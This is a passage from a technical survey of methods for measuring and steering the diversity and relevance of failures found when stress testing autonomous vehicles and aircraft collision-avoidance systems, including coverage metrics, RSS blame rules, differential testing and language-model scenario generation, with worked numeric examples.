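The sum has $k^2$ terms, but the formula divides by only $k$, so the result equals $2k$ times the variance of the failures, added up over all the coordinates. If the spread of the failures stays the same, the score grows in proportion to their number, so a method that finds twice as many failures would get twice the score without finding anything different. For example, copying every failure in A once would double the score from 200 to 400.

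Parashar and colleagues' coverage values do not simply rise with the number of failures. In tests on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, the variant of their method with the highest coverage (0.91) found the fewest failures at the lower of two severity thresholds. They may have used a different normalisation in practice. They compute distances between scenario parameters or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a scenario. Each scenario is represented by 3 numbers for a four-legged robot and 384 for one of the driving tasks. They acknowledge that their approach depends on a representation in which distances are meaningful.

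Standard deviation is another measure of spread. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, use it for two properties of a crash:

$$\sigma_z = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(z_i - \bar z)^2},$$

where $z$ is either the point of impact on the tested car or the relative speed at impact, and $\bar z$ is its mean. Their method places a new vehicle in contact with the tested car and then reconstructs its path backwards in time. The standard deviation was 86.2° for the point of impact and 4.75 metres per second for the speed. Three earlier methods reached between 29.9° and 80.1°, and between 3.14 and 3.37 metres per second.

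These scores are easy to understand and do not grow automatically with the number of crashes, but they share the weakness of the mean distance. The first score appears from its unit to be the ordinary standard deviation of an angle. If so, a set with half its impacts at the front of the car and half at the rear would score 90°, which is higher than the best result. The two scores also treat position and speed separately, so a set in which every fast impact is at the front and every slow one at the rear can have the same scores as a set with every combination.

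### How much of a space the failures reach

Instead of measuring the distances between failures, a tester can lay out a space in advance and check which parts of it contain a failure. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* does this with dispersion over a grid of disturbance trajectories:

$$C_{\text{disp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_j}{g}\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of grid points, $g$ is the spacing between them, and $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest failure. A grid point contributes fully if a failure lies on it and nothing if the nearest failure is at least $g$ away. For the impacts on the car, the grid points are 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. Set A has failures on the two end points, and the other three are at least 2.5 from any failure, so it scores 2/5 = 0.40. Set B scores 0.68.

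Adding a failure can never lower this score, so a method that finds more failures has an advantage. In a test with an inverted pendulum, a sampler that used gradients of the simulation scored 0.75, and direct Monte Carlo sampling scored 0.024. Each method drew 10,000 samples, but the gradient-based sampler found about 9,800 failures and direct Monte Carlo found about 30. The scores do not show how much of the gap would remain if the methods were compared on 30 failures each.

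The score is also hard to interpret on its own. At a crosswalk, the same gradient-based sampler scored only 0.020, although 78 per cent of its runs ended in a crash. It may have missed many kinds of crash, or crashes may be possible in only a small part of the space. In long runs, the grid becomes too large. The pendulum receives 50 torques, one at each step, so a full grid with only two values per torque would have $2^{50}$ points, or about $10^{15}$. A tester would need to reduce the number of dimensions or use only a sample of the grid.

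An archive avoids the large grid by using a few features. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, reviews searches that divide a space of chosen features into cells and keep the best scenario found for each one. For a kitchen robot, the features might be how rationally the user behaves and how far the pot is from the stove. If the archive has $m$ cells, two scores follow:

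$$\text{share filled} = \frac{\text{number of cells with a scenario}}{m}, \qquad J = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(\theta_i).$$

The quality $f(\theta_i)$ of the scenario in cell $i$ is never negative, and an empty cell adds 0 to the total $J$. In a search for failures, a higher $f$ might mean that the robot performed worse. $J$ combines diversity with severity, so it can be high even when the scenarios lack diversity. For example, two cells with a quality of 10 each give a total of 20, while five cells with a quality of 3 each give 15.

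If the impacts on the car are sorted into four equal cells, set B fills all four and set A fills two, which reverses the ranking by mean distance. But the result depends on where the boundaries fall. The set {2.4, 2.6, 7.4, 7.6} also fills all four cells, although it contains two pairs of near-copies. A tester can move the boundaries slightly and check whether the ranking changes. The count should also include only cells that contain a failure. An archive keeps the best scenario in each cell even if that run was safe, so its share of filled cells can be high when it has found few failures.

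Drawing scenarios at random can leave parts of an archive empty. If one feature is the average distance between objects in a room, random placement produces almost the same average every time. Nikolaidis points out that very crowded and very spread-out rooms would then hardly ever appear. An empty cell may therefore mean either that the search never tried a scenario of that kind or that none exists.

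Diversity can also be scored without a grid or cells, by counting the most failures that can be chosen so that every two are more than a distance $t$ apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova discuss this score under the name #Circles. With $t = 2$, it is 2 for A and 4 for B. The tester has to choose $t$ carefully, because the score is 1 for every set if $t$ is very large and counts every distinct failure if $t$ is very small.

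The table compares these scores for A, for B, for A with a new impact at 5, and for A with a copy of every failure.

| Score | A | B | A plus a failure at 5 | A with every failure copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 6.67 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Squared distances, as Parashar and colleagues print the sum | 200 | 90 | 200 | 400 |
| Standard deviation | 5.00 | 3.35 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
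| Grid dispersion | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cells filled, out of four | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Failures more than 2 apart | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The first three scores rank A above B, and none of them rises when the search finds the new impact. The last three rank B above A, rise with the new impact and do not change when every failure is duplicated. They are therefore better suited to a tester who wants to find as many failure modes as possible.

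### Comparison with a reference sample

The scores so far don't measure whether a set of failures matches those that would really occur. To check this, a tester needs a reference sample from the failure distribution, usually from a very long run of direct Monte Carlo sampling. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) developed two scores for comparing generated images with real ones, and *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling* applies them to failures.

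Let $X_1, \dots, X_N$ be the reference failures and $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$ the ones that the search generated. Around each $X_i$, draw a ball $B_i$ that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference failures. The balls are small where reference failures are crowded and large where they are sparse. Then

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[Y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } Y_j \in B_i],$$

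where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Density is the average number of balls that contain a generated failure, divided by $k$. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated failure. This density is a score for a set and has no direct connection with a probability density.

Density equals 1 on average when the two samples come from the same distribution. The distance from $X_i$ to a generated failure is then equally likely to have any rank among the distances from $X_i$ to the other reference failures. The generated failure therefore falls inside $B_i$ with probability $k/N$, and inside $k$ of the $N$ balls on average. In a crowded region, a generated failure can lie inside many more than $k$ balls, so density can exceed 1.

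For example, suppose the reference failures are at 0, 2, 10 and 13 on a line, with $k = 1$. The balls around 0 and 2 have radius 2, and those around 10 and 13 have radius 3. Four failures at 1 each lie inside two balls, so their density is 2, but their coverage is only 0.5. Two failures at 1 and two at 11.5 also have a density of 2, but their coverage is 1. A tester therefore cannot tell from density whether a search has missed a whole group of failures.

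Density can also hide failures that are unlike any in the reference sample. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give an example with $k = 2$ and three generated samples. Two of them lie inside three balls each and contribute 3/2 each, while the third lies outside every ball and contributes 0. The average is 1, which looks perfect. They propose limiting each sample's contribution to 1, which lowers the score to 2/3. They also limit the radius of the balls, because the ball around an isolated reference point can otherwise be very large. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density also becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows.

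Coverage is the better of the two for detecting mode collapse, but even a perfect sampler would usually score below 1. A reference failure stays uncovered if its $k$ nearest neighbours, counting both samples together, are all reference failures. With samples of equal size, each neighbour is about equally likely to come from either sample, so this happens with probability about $1/2^k$. For $k = 5$, the expected coverage is about 0.969. Naeem and colleagues recommend choosing $k$ and the sample sizes so that a perfect sampler's expected coverage is above 0.95.

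Coverage depends strongly on the sizes of the samples. If a perfect sampler returned only 100 failures for comparison with 1,000 reference failures, each neighbour would come from the reference sample with probability of about 10/11, and the expected coverage would be $1 - (10/11)^5 \approx 0.38$. A tester who compared this with a coverage of 0.97 for 1,000 failures might wrongly conclude that the sampler had missed most of the distribution.

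*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling* avoids this problem by comparing 1,000 failures from direct Monte Carlo sampling with 1,000 samples from each method, using $k = 5$. In a simulated lunar landing, 91 per cent of the runs that adaptive stress testing generated were failures, but its coverage was only 0.031. For a diffusion model, 67 per cent of the runs were failures, and coverage was 0.876. The reference sample for this problem took two billion simulations, or 520 days on a single processor core. If a system is much safer than the lander, or its simulator much slower, a tester may not be able to collect a reference sample.

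Even a large reference sample can miss rare failure modes. If a mode accounts for one in 2,000 failures, a sample of 1,000 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none from that mode. In that case, a search that found the mode would not increase its coverage, and its density would fall because the new failures lie outside every ball.

Coverage also takes no account of how many failures fall inside each ball. A search with 99 per cent of its failures in one mode and 1 per cent in another can cover both, even if the two are equally likely in reality. Salvy and colleagues address this by giving a reference sample full credit only if its ball contains at least $k$ generated samples, and partial credit if it contains fewer:

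$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[Y_j \in B_i],\; 1\Big).$$

They then rescale the result so that a score of 0.8 means that 80 per cent of the samples are good. They tested this on images and synthetic data. The change would be useful to a tester who needs failures to appear in the sample as often as they naturally occur, but it matters less to one who only wants to find each failure mode once.

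### Choosing a score

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three conditions for a diversity score. The score should rise when the distance between any two objects increases, rise when a duplicate is replaced with something new, and change only slightly when the distances change slightly. None of the 14 existing measures they examined meets all three conditions. The mean pairwise distance fails the second, and the Vendi Score fails the first two.

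Mironov and Prokhorenkova also constructed two scores that meet all the conditions. One takes the subset of each size, from two upwards, whose pairwise distances have the largest product, and adds up these products. Any subset with a duplicate has a product of 0, so copies add nothing. This score is 10 for A and 8,919 for B. The difference looks so large because larger subsets multiply more distances together. A variant that uses the geometric mean of the distances gives 10 and about 19. Both scores are too slow to compute for large sets, though Mironov and Prokhorenkova suggest that computing them may be practical for about 100 objects.

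Their conditions apply only to sets of the same size, but searches rarely return the same number of failures. To compare variety alone, a tester can draw random subsets of equal size from each search's failures and average the scores for each search. If the tester instead compares searches after the same number of simulations, the result also depends on how efficiently each search finds failures. A high score under either procedure doesn't guarantee that the tests were useful.

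| Score | What it needs | What it rewards | How to raise it without finding a new failure mode | Effect of adding more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | Labels | Each new type | Split one label into several | Rises until every type has appeared |
| Effective number of types | Labels | Equal shares of each type | Discard failures of the commonest type | Can rise or fall |
| Mean pairwise distance | A distance | Failures at opposite extremes | Discard failures in the middle | Can rise or fall |
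| Squared distances divided by $k$ | A distance | Wide spread and many failures | Copy every failure | Grows in proportion to the number if the spread stays the same |
| Standard deviation of collision points or speeds | Measurements at impact | Values far from the average | Collect more failures at the two extremes | Can rise or fall |
| Grid dispersion | A grid and a distance | Failures close to many grid points | Add variations that reach more grid points | Never falls; at most 1 |
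| Density | A reference sample and $k$ | Failures in crowded regions | Repeat a failure from a crowded region | Can rise or fall |
| Coverage | A reference sample and $k$ | Failures near many reference failures | Add failures throughout a known mode | Never falls; at most 1 |
| Share of cells filled | Features and cell boundaries | At least one failure in each cell | Add near-copies on both sides of a boundary | Never falls; at most 1 |
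| Total quality | Cells and a quality score | Severe failures in many cells | Make known failures more severe | Never falls |

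## Choosing which failures count as informative

A varied set of crashes is of little use to a car's designer if no driving policy could have avoided them. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) criticized the standard method for finding such crashes in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. In all 25 failures that the search found in one of their tests, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped well short of the crosswalk. The car did nothing wrong, but these runs still solve the formal problem because they are likely and end in a state that the tester defined as a failure.

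Researchers have tried to steer the search towards more useful failures by assigning blame, comparing two systems, drawing on expert knowledge and describing failures in words. These methods all depend on someone's expectations of what a useful failure looks like, so they can hide failures that nobody expected.

### Crashes that are the car's fault

Corso and colleagues counted a crash as a failure only if the car was at least partly to blame. To assign blame, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car surrounded by traffic cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. RSS therefore requires only that a car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers, and it expresses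 this legal duty of care in formulas.

For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1 + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}}\right),$$

where $v_1$ is the speed of the rear car, $v_2$ is the speed of the front car and $\rho$ is the response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at rate $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, as hard as it can. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

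Corso and colleagues set $a$ to 0.98 m/s², both braking rates to 6.86 m/s² and the response time to zero, because their simulated car reacts without delay. If the rear car drives at 12.5 m/s and the front car at 11.1 m/s, the safe distance is (12.5² − 11.1²)/13.72 ≈ 2.4 metres. With a response time of one second, it would be 17.3 metres. In one of their test cases, two cars start at these speeds 17 metres apart, which would already be too close with the one-second response time. The researchers warn that such settings affect which failures the search finds.

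RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. If the lengthwise distance was the last to become too short, the car must brake. If the sideways distance was the last, the car must stop moving sideways towards the other road user. A time step is improper if the car does not respond as the rules require. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions in a mathematical model of moving cars.

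Let $f_{\text{imp}}(\tau)$ be the fraction of improper time steps in a run $\tau$. The new failure set is

$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau \in E : f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\},$$

where the tester chooses the threshold $f_{\text{crit}}$. A run in this set earns 0 at the end. A run that reaches the time limit without such a crash earns

$$-\alpha - \beta f_{\text{imp}}(\tau).$$

The sign of the second term appears to be wrong. Corso and colleagues replaced the distance between car and pedestrian with $f_{\text{imp}}$, assuming that a run with more improper driving is more likely to end in a collision. The minus sign correctly penalised a large distance, but it now penalises improper driving, which a search for crashes should reward. With the constants from their standard reward, α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, a run with no improper driving scores −10,000 and one with 50 per cent improper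 driving scores −10,500. The formula therefore steers the solver towards proper driving until it finds a blameworthy crash. Changing the term to $+\beta f_{\text{imp}}$ would fix this.

We can't tell from the experiment which sign the software used. With either sign, a blameworthy crash scores at least 9,000 points more at the end than a run without one, so a solver that finds such a crash will rank it higher. The simulator also needs to continue after a blameless crash, because a run that stopped there, before the time limit, would not receive the final penalty.

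The researchers trained one solver with the standard reward and another with the RSS reward, both on a scenario with one pedestrian at a crosswalk. They drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each solver and kept those that ended in a collision. With the standard reward, the car was blameless in most collisions. With the RSS reward, the car drove improperly in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than 25 per cent of the time steps. In one example, sensor noise made the car keep driving when a pedestrian stepped out in front of it.

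The experiment used RSS to define both the reward and the measure of success, so it shows that a solver can find crashes in which the car is at fault under RSS. It does not test whether engineers learn more from these crashes than from others.

Some crashes in which the car follows the RSS rules may also deserve attention. In one crash from the standard search, a pedestrian walked into the side of a car that was slowing down as it drove past. Because the pedestrian approached from the side, RSS required only that the car not move sideways. A more cautious driver might have stopped before the crosswalk. The threshold $f_{\text{crit}}$ can also hide failures. If a car drives properly for 90 time steps and then fails to brake during the last 10, $f_{\text{imp}}$ is 0.1, and a search with $f_{\text{crit}} = 0.2$ ignores the crash.

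The advantage of RSS is that its assumptions are explicit. A tester can lower the threshold to zero, change the response time or run the standard search as well to see which crashes the rules exclude. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted carmakers and regulators to agree on the parameter values, which would at least stop each company from choosing values under which its own cars are not to blame.

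### Failures that another system avoids

Differential stress testing uses a baseline system, instead of rules about blame, to choose which failures count. It searches for runs in which the system under test fails but the baseline does not, as in the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS described earlier. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators that differed only in their collision-avoidance software and gave both the same random seeds.

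For simulator $i$, let $u_i$ be $R_E$ if the run ends in failure and $-d_i$ if it does not, where $d_i$ is the miss distance. The total reward is

$$u_1 - u_2 + \sum_t \left(\log p_t^{(1)} + \log p_t^{(2)}\right),$$

where the sum favours runs that are likely in both simulators. If both systems fail, the $R_E$ terms cancel, so the outcome earns no more than two safe passes at equal distances.

As in the ordinary search, the payoff $R_E$ has to be large. If it were zero, a safe run in which the aircraft passed 600 feet apart with ACAS X and 6,000 feet apart with TCAS would earn 5,400 for its outcome. A run in which ACAS X failed and TCAS kept the aircraft 1,000 feet apart would earn only 1,000.

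A tester could instead run an ordinary search on ACAS X and replay each failure with TCAS. But nothing would guide that search towards failures that TCAS avoids.

The differential search found fewer near mid-air collisions with ACAS X as the system under test than with TCAS, in line with random simulations, but engineers can learn more from the individual encounters than from these totals. ACAS X tends to warn pilots later than TCAS, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts. In one set of simulated encounters, it issued 121,267 alerts, compared with 252,656 for TCAS. But waiting can leave too little time to avoid a collision. In one encounter the search found, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second towards another in level flight. ACAS X warned its pilot too late, while TCAS warned both pilots earlier and kept the aircraft apart.

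With the roles reversed, the search found encounters in which TCAS changed its advice at a bad moment. In one, the aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS told the pilots to change altitude and then reversed its instructions, but by the time they responded, the aircraft had already crossed. They crossed three times in all before the near mid-air collision. ACAS X chose a direction slightly earlier and kept to it. Lee and colleagues suggest that ACAS X's better tracking of altitude may explain the difference.

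A failure that the baseline avoids is probably avoidable, but the comparison does not prove it. Once the two systems behave differently, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulators. The baseline may have avoided the failure because the pilots in its simulator manoeuvred less aggressively. If the simulator allows it, a tester can check by replaying the same disturbances with both systems.

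The search also does not reward failures that both systems share. The three-aircraft deadlock described earlier is one example, since the developers of both TCAS and ACAS X were working on it. Lee and colleagues found it with an ordinary search, so differential testing is best used alongside one. It is particularly useful for checking whether a new version of a system has introduced faults.

### Dangerous states that people identify

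In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) wanted to test a driving controller in traffic where every vehicle follows high-level commands such as "brake" or "change lane left". They had no good probability model for these commands, and they worried that a hand-designed reward would limit the kinds of failure the search could find. So they had people label moments from simulated runs as dangerous or safe, and trained a neural network to predict the labels.

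The network is Bayesian, which means that its output varies when it processes the same input repeatedly. If the outputs have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the reward for each step before the end is

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s),$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $h(s)$ is a simpler measure based on the distance to the car ahead. The purpose is to rely more on $h$ when the network is uncertain. But the outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 0.25, and the network's prediction always keeps at least 75 per cent of the weight. Du and Driggs-Campbell also describe $h$ as the distance itself, which would reward longer gaps. A search for danger needs the opposite sign.

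This reward contains no probabilities, so the search no longer favours likely crashes. A crash earns 0, while every step that the network rates as dangerous earns a positive amount. The best run therefore stays dangerous for as long as possible and crashes before time runs out.

The test took place on a simulated three-lane highway with 40 vehicles. At each step, tree search chose one of five commands for each of the eight vehicles nearest the car under test. The researchers compared their reward with $h$ alone and with the difference between the controller's value for the best action and its average value over all actions. This difference can be misleading because it is high when a car safely follows another with traffic on both sides, where only one action is good but nothing is wrong. Just before an unavoidable crash, it is low because all actions are equally bad.

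Using the controller's own measure in the reward increased unsafe driving only slightly. With human labels, the median share of time steps that were improper under RSS rose from 21 to 32 per cent in one of two starting set-ups. RSS played no part in this reward, so it is a more independent check here than in the crosswalk experiment. Du and Driggs-Campbell also report that the failures were more diverse, but they base this on a wider spread in the share of dangerous steps, which similar rear-end crashes could also produce if the cars followed too closely for different lengths of time.

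People can label only the states they see and the dangers they recognise. The labelled runs came from random simulation and an earlier search, so the network had no examples of situations that neither had reached. The method still counts any crash as a failure, even if the network rated the situation as safe until the last moment. Testers could also have people label the newly found runs, then retrain the network.

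### Scenarios from crash records

Crash records can contain dangers that an expert would not think of. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles from the US road-safety regulator's records. They removed crashes with censored descriptions, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements.

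The researchers described each crash by its road type, the movements of the two vehicles and whether there was a work zone. Of the 25 combinations they allowed, 14 appeared in the records. One combination, two vehicles going straight at an intersection with no work zone, accounted for 104 of the 235 crashes. Sampling crashes at random would therefore produce many similar tests, so the researchers sorted the crashes into 20 clusters and made one scenario for each. A language model rewrote a crash description to suit the simulator, converted it into a scenario and adjusted the scenario to bring the vehicles closer together.

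The result matched the intended combination in 17 of the 20 scenarios, and the clusters covered 11 of the 14 combinations in the records. Four scenarios produced a collision before any adjustment. These were the three meant to have work zones and one to which the language model had added a work zone by mistake. The driving policy often hit the cones, a weakness that a test with only two cars would miss. One round of adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of the other 16 scenarios.

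The filters removed about 90 per cent of the crashes, including all those in which a vehicle was reversing. The records include only failures that have already happened to cars on the road, so a new driving system may fail in ways they do not cover. Parashar and Fan suggest using a language model to invent crash descriptions for combinations with no records. They had already done something similar for one cluster whose records gave no details of the crash. Invented descriptions can fill gaps, but they lack the main advantage of crash records, which is that the events really happened.

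### Sorting failures into readable categories

Engineers can also let the search run freely and decide afterwards which failures matter. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) developed a way to sort failures into categories with plain-English descriptions. They applied it to 10,000 simulated encounters from the stress testing of ACAS X, of which 863 ended in a near mid-air collision. The data for each encounter included 77 variables recorded every second for 50 seconds.

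Their method builds a decision tree, which sorts encounters by a series of yes-or-no questions. An ordinary tree asks about one variable at one moment, such as whether the climb rate at second 20 is above a threshold. It can miss the same manoeuvre at second 25. The new tree uses temporal logic, which can express "at some point" and "at all times". One possible question is whether, at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding. A hand-written grammar defines the permitted questions, and an evolutionary algorithm searches for good ones. Each question receives the score

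$$w_1 I_G + w_2 N_e,$$

where lower is better, $N_e$ measures the length of the question, and $I_G$ measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. If a share $p$ of a group's encounters are collisions, the group contributes $2p(1-p)$ to $I_G$.

The formula gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. A question that separates only two collisions from everything else has an $I_G$ of 0.157. A question that puts 800 of the 863 collisions in a group with 200 safe encounters has a higher, and therefore worse, $I_G$ of 0.334, although it is far more useful. Weighting the groups by size, as decision trees usually do, would reverse this ranking, with 0.157 for the first question and 0.045 for the second. If the software followed the printed formula, the equal weighting may explain why one of the categories contains only two encounters.

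One tree produced 16 categories, six of them for near mid-air collisions. Two of the six match patterns from the manual sorting described earlier. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded to a warning. The other contains only two encounters, in which an aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another, and probably no reasonable system could have handled them in time. In a third category, the aircraft crossed in altitude and began to separate, so ACAS X issued no warning, but the aircraft then turned back towards each other. Engineers can dismiss or investigate each category as a whole instead of judging hundreds of collisions separately.

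The tree's average recall for the two classes, collisions and safe encounters, was 91 per cent on encounters not used to train it, compared with 81 per cent for an ordinary decision tree. But the tree can describe only patterns that the grammar allows, so it may put a collision in an unsuitable category if the collision depends on a relationship that the grammar cannot express. Such collisions remain in the data, and engineers can look for them among the encounters that the tree misclassifies.

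### Scenarios proposed by language models

Language models can draw on general knowledge about accidents without a hand-written grammar. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, gave GPT-4o-mini an existing scenario and asked it to predict what would happen, plan a way to make the scenario harder and change the numbers to match. They then ran the revised scenario. If the revision was unsuccessful, for example because it made the task easier, broke the rules of the simulation or changed too much, they added it to later prompts.

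The researchers compared this method with MDPFuzz, which changes scenarios at random. Both methods ran 3,000 tests of the aircraft system and 2,000 of each of the other systems. To count distinct states, they divided the range of each variable into equal intervals. In the table, the first number in each cell is for MDPFuzz and the second for the language model.

| System under test | Failures | Distinct starting states | Distinct final states |
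|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 56 / 150 | 22 / 22 | 20 / 29 |
| Two-legged walker | 92 / 197 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Car trained by reinforcement learning | 80 / 297 | 34 / 164 | 76 / 287 |
| Car trained by imitation | 129 / 198 | 44 / 96 | 105 / 167 |
| Group of cooperating agents | 111 / 180 | 109 / 169 | 111 / 175 |

The language model found more failures every time, but not always a wider variety of them. For the aircraft system, it found 2.7 times as many failures, but they came from the same number of distinct starting states. Variety increased most clearly for the car trained by reinforcement learning.

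Xu and colleagues also note that language models tend to produce common patterns and round numbers. A model asked to change 1.5 slightly is more likely to return 1 or 2 than 1.7. This is a problem when a scenario is already close to failure and needs only a small change, so the researchers changed those scenarios at random and used the language model for the rest. The combination found more failures than the language model alone, with 5 to 56 per cent fewer calls to it, depending on the system. They tested only GPT-4o-mini and one other model from 2024, so newer models may handle small changes better.

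*SPHINX* raises the more basic objection that scenario generators based on language models mainly follow patterns in text and accident reports, not evidence about the weaknesses of the system under test. They may therefore produce familiar accidents that this system handles well. The usual response is to give the model feedback from the simulator.

*Teach-to-Crash* does this with two language models. A small model proposes scenarios, and a larger one gives it new instructions when the collision rate or the time to collision stops improving. In the faster of two set-ups, scenarios written under these instructions made up 78 per cent of all scenarios and 77 per cent of the collisions. Their collision rate was 90.8 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for scenarios written without instructions. These figures do not show that the instructions helped, although the two groups are not directly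 comparable because the larger model steps in only when progress has stalled.

The same study also measures how many collisions were avoidable. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The required stopping distance in metres is

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. By this definition, 39.8 per cent of collisions were avoidable when the car's target speed was 60 miles per hour, and 80.3 per cent when it was 48. The stopping distance is about 57 metres at the higher speed and 37 metres at the lower one. A clear gap of 45 metres therefore makes a crash avoidable at 48 miles per hour but not at 60, unless there is space to the side. The car's own controller sets the speed, so the definition can excuse a car for driving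 too fast.

A language model can also help engineers check whether they have fixed a known fault. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) extracts the cause of a failure from the record of a run and asks a language model to vary the vehicles, routes and weather while keeping that cause. For example, the model might change the weather but keep the conflict between two vehicles' routes. If the car passes the original test after a software update but fails the variations, the update has probably fixed only one version of the problem. Because the variations share a cause, a tester who counted each one as a new failure mode would overstate the variety of the results.

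## Keeping failures apart during the search

A search that counts only blameworthy crashes can still return the same one repeatedly. To avoid this, the search must account for what it has already found. Researchers have tried rewarding the solver more for failures that differ from earlier ones, keeping an archive with a place for each kind of scenario, and protecting small groups of scenarios so that the most severe group does not displace the others. Some have replaced the search for failures with a search for any new behaviour.

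### A reward for difference

Corso and colleagues tested a bonus for difference in the same 2019 study as their blame reward. The bonus depends on the distance between trajectories. Because runs can have different lengths, they divide each trajectory into $n$ consecutive segments and replace each segment with its centre of mass, which is the average position of its points. If the centres are $c_1, \dots, c_n$ in one run and $c'_1, \dots, c'_n$ in another, the distance is

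$$D(\tau, \tau') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_i - c'_i \rVert.$$

Suppose a pedestrian's successive positions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres in one run and 0, 2 and 4 metres in another. With three segments, the centres are 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 in the first run and 0, 2 and 4 in the second, so the distance between the runs is 0.5 metres. The second pedestrian walked twice as fast, but dividing the runs into segments removes most of the difference in timing. A slow and a fast collision on the same path can therefore look almost identical.

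In the standard reward, every failure earns a payoff of 0. Corso and colleagues replace this with

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} D(\tau, \tau_i),$$

where $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_\mu$ are the best failures so far, ranked by total reward. The tester sets the maximum length of this list, $k$, and the weight $\gamma$, which determines how much difference is worth compared with likelihood. Unlikely disturbances still cost the solver reward, and a safe run still gets a large penalty. The formula would divide by zero for the first failure, which presumably earns no bonus.

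The earlier example with one disturbance and two ways to fail shows the effect of $\gamma$. The system fails if the disturbance is above 3 or below −3.2. The log-density at −3.2 is 0.62 lower than at 3, and the two points are 6.2 apart. Once the search has found the crash at 3, any $\gamma$ above 0.1 makes the crash at −3.2 the better choice. But if $\gamma$ is 5, the solver chooses −5, because the extra distance adds more to the score than the lower likelihood takes away. The density there is about 1,600 times lower than at −3.2, so the tester gets a needlessly unlikely version of the second crash.

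The bonus for the same crash also changes as the list grows. If the list contains one crash at 3 and nine at −3.2, another crash at −3.2 earns a bonus of 0.62$\gamma$ and another at 3 earns 5.58$\gamma$. This pushes the solver back towards the crash it has found less often. However, tree search averages past rewards, so a branch can keep a high value after its crashes are no longer new. A neural network has a similar problem because its reward depends on a list it does not observe.

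Averaging the distances can also reward the solver more for repeating a known failure than for finding a new one, and the mean pairwise distance has the same fault. Suppose three known crashes hit the side of a car at 0, 0 and 10 on a scale from front to rear. A second impact at 10 is on average 6.67 from the known ones, while a new impact at 5 is on average only 5 from them, so the repeat gets the larger reward. Using the distance to the nearest known failure would fix this, since the repeat's distance would be zero.

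### Two cars and two pedestrians

The test scenario for this reward is a crosswalk on a single-lane road. The lead car starts 20 metres before the crosswalk and the second car 37 metres before it. Two pedestrians, one on each side, start 3 metres from the centre of the lane and walk towards it at half a metre per second. A run fails if the lead car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car comes within half a metre of the lead car.

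Corso and colleagues ran tree search for the same number of iterations with each reward and asked for the 25 best failures.

| Type of failure | Standard reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car follows the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |

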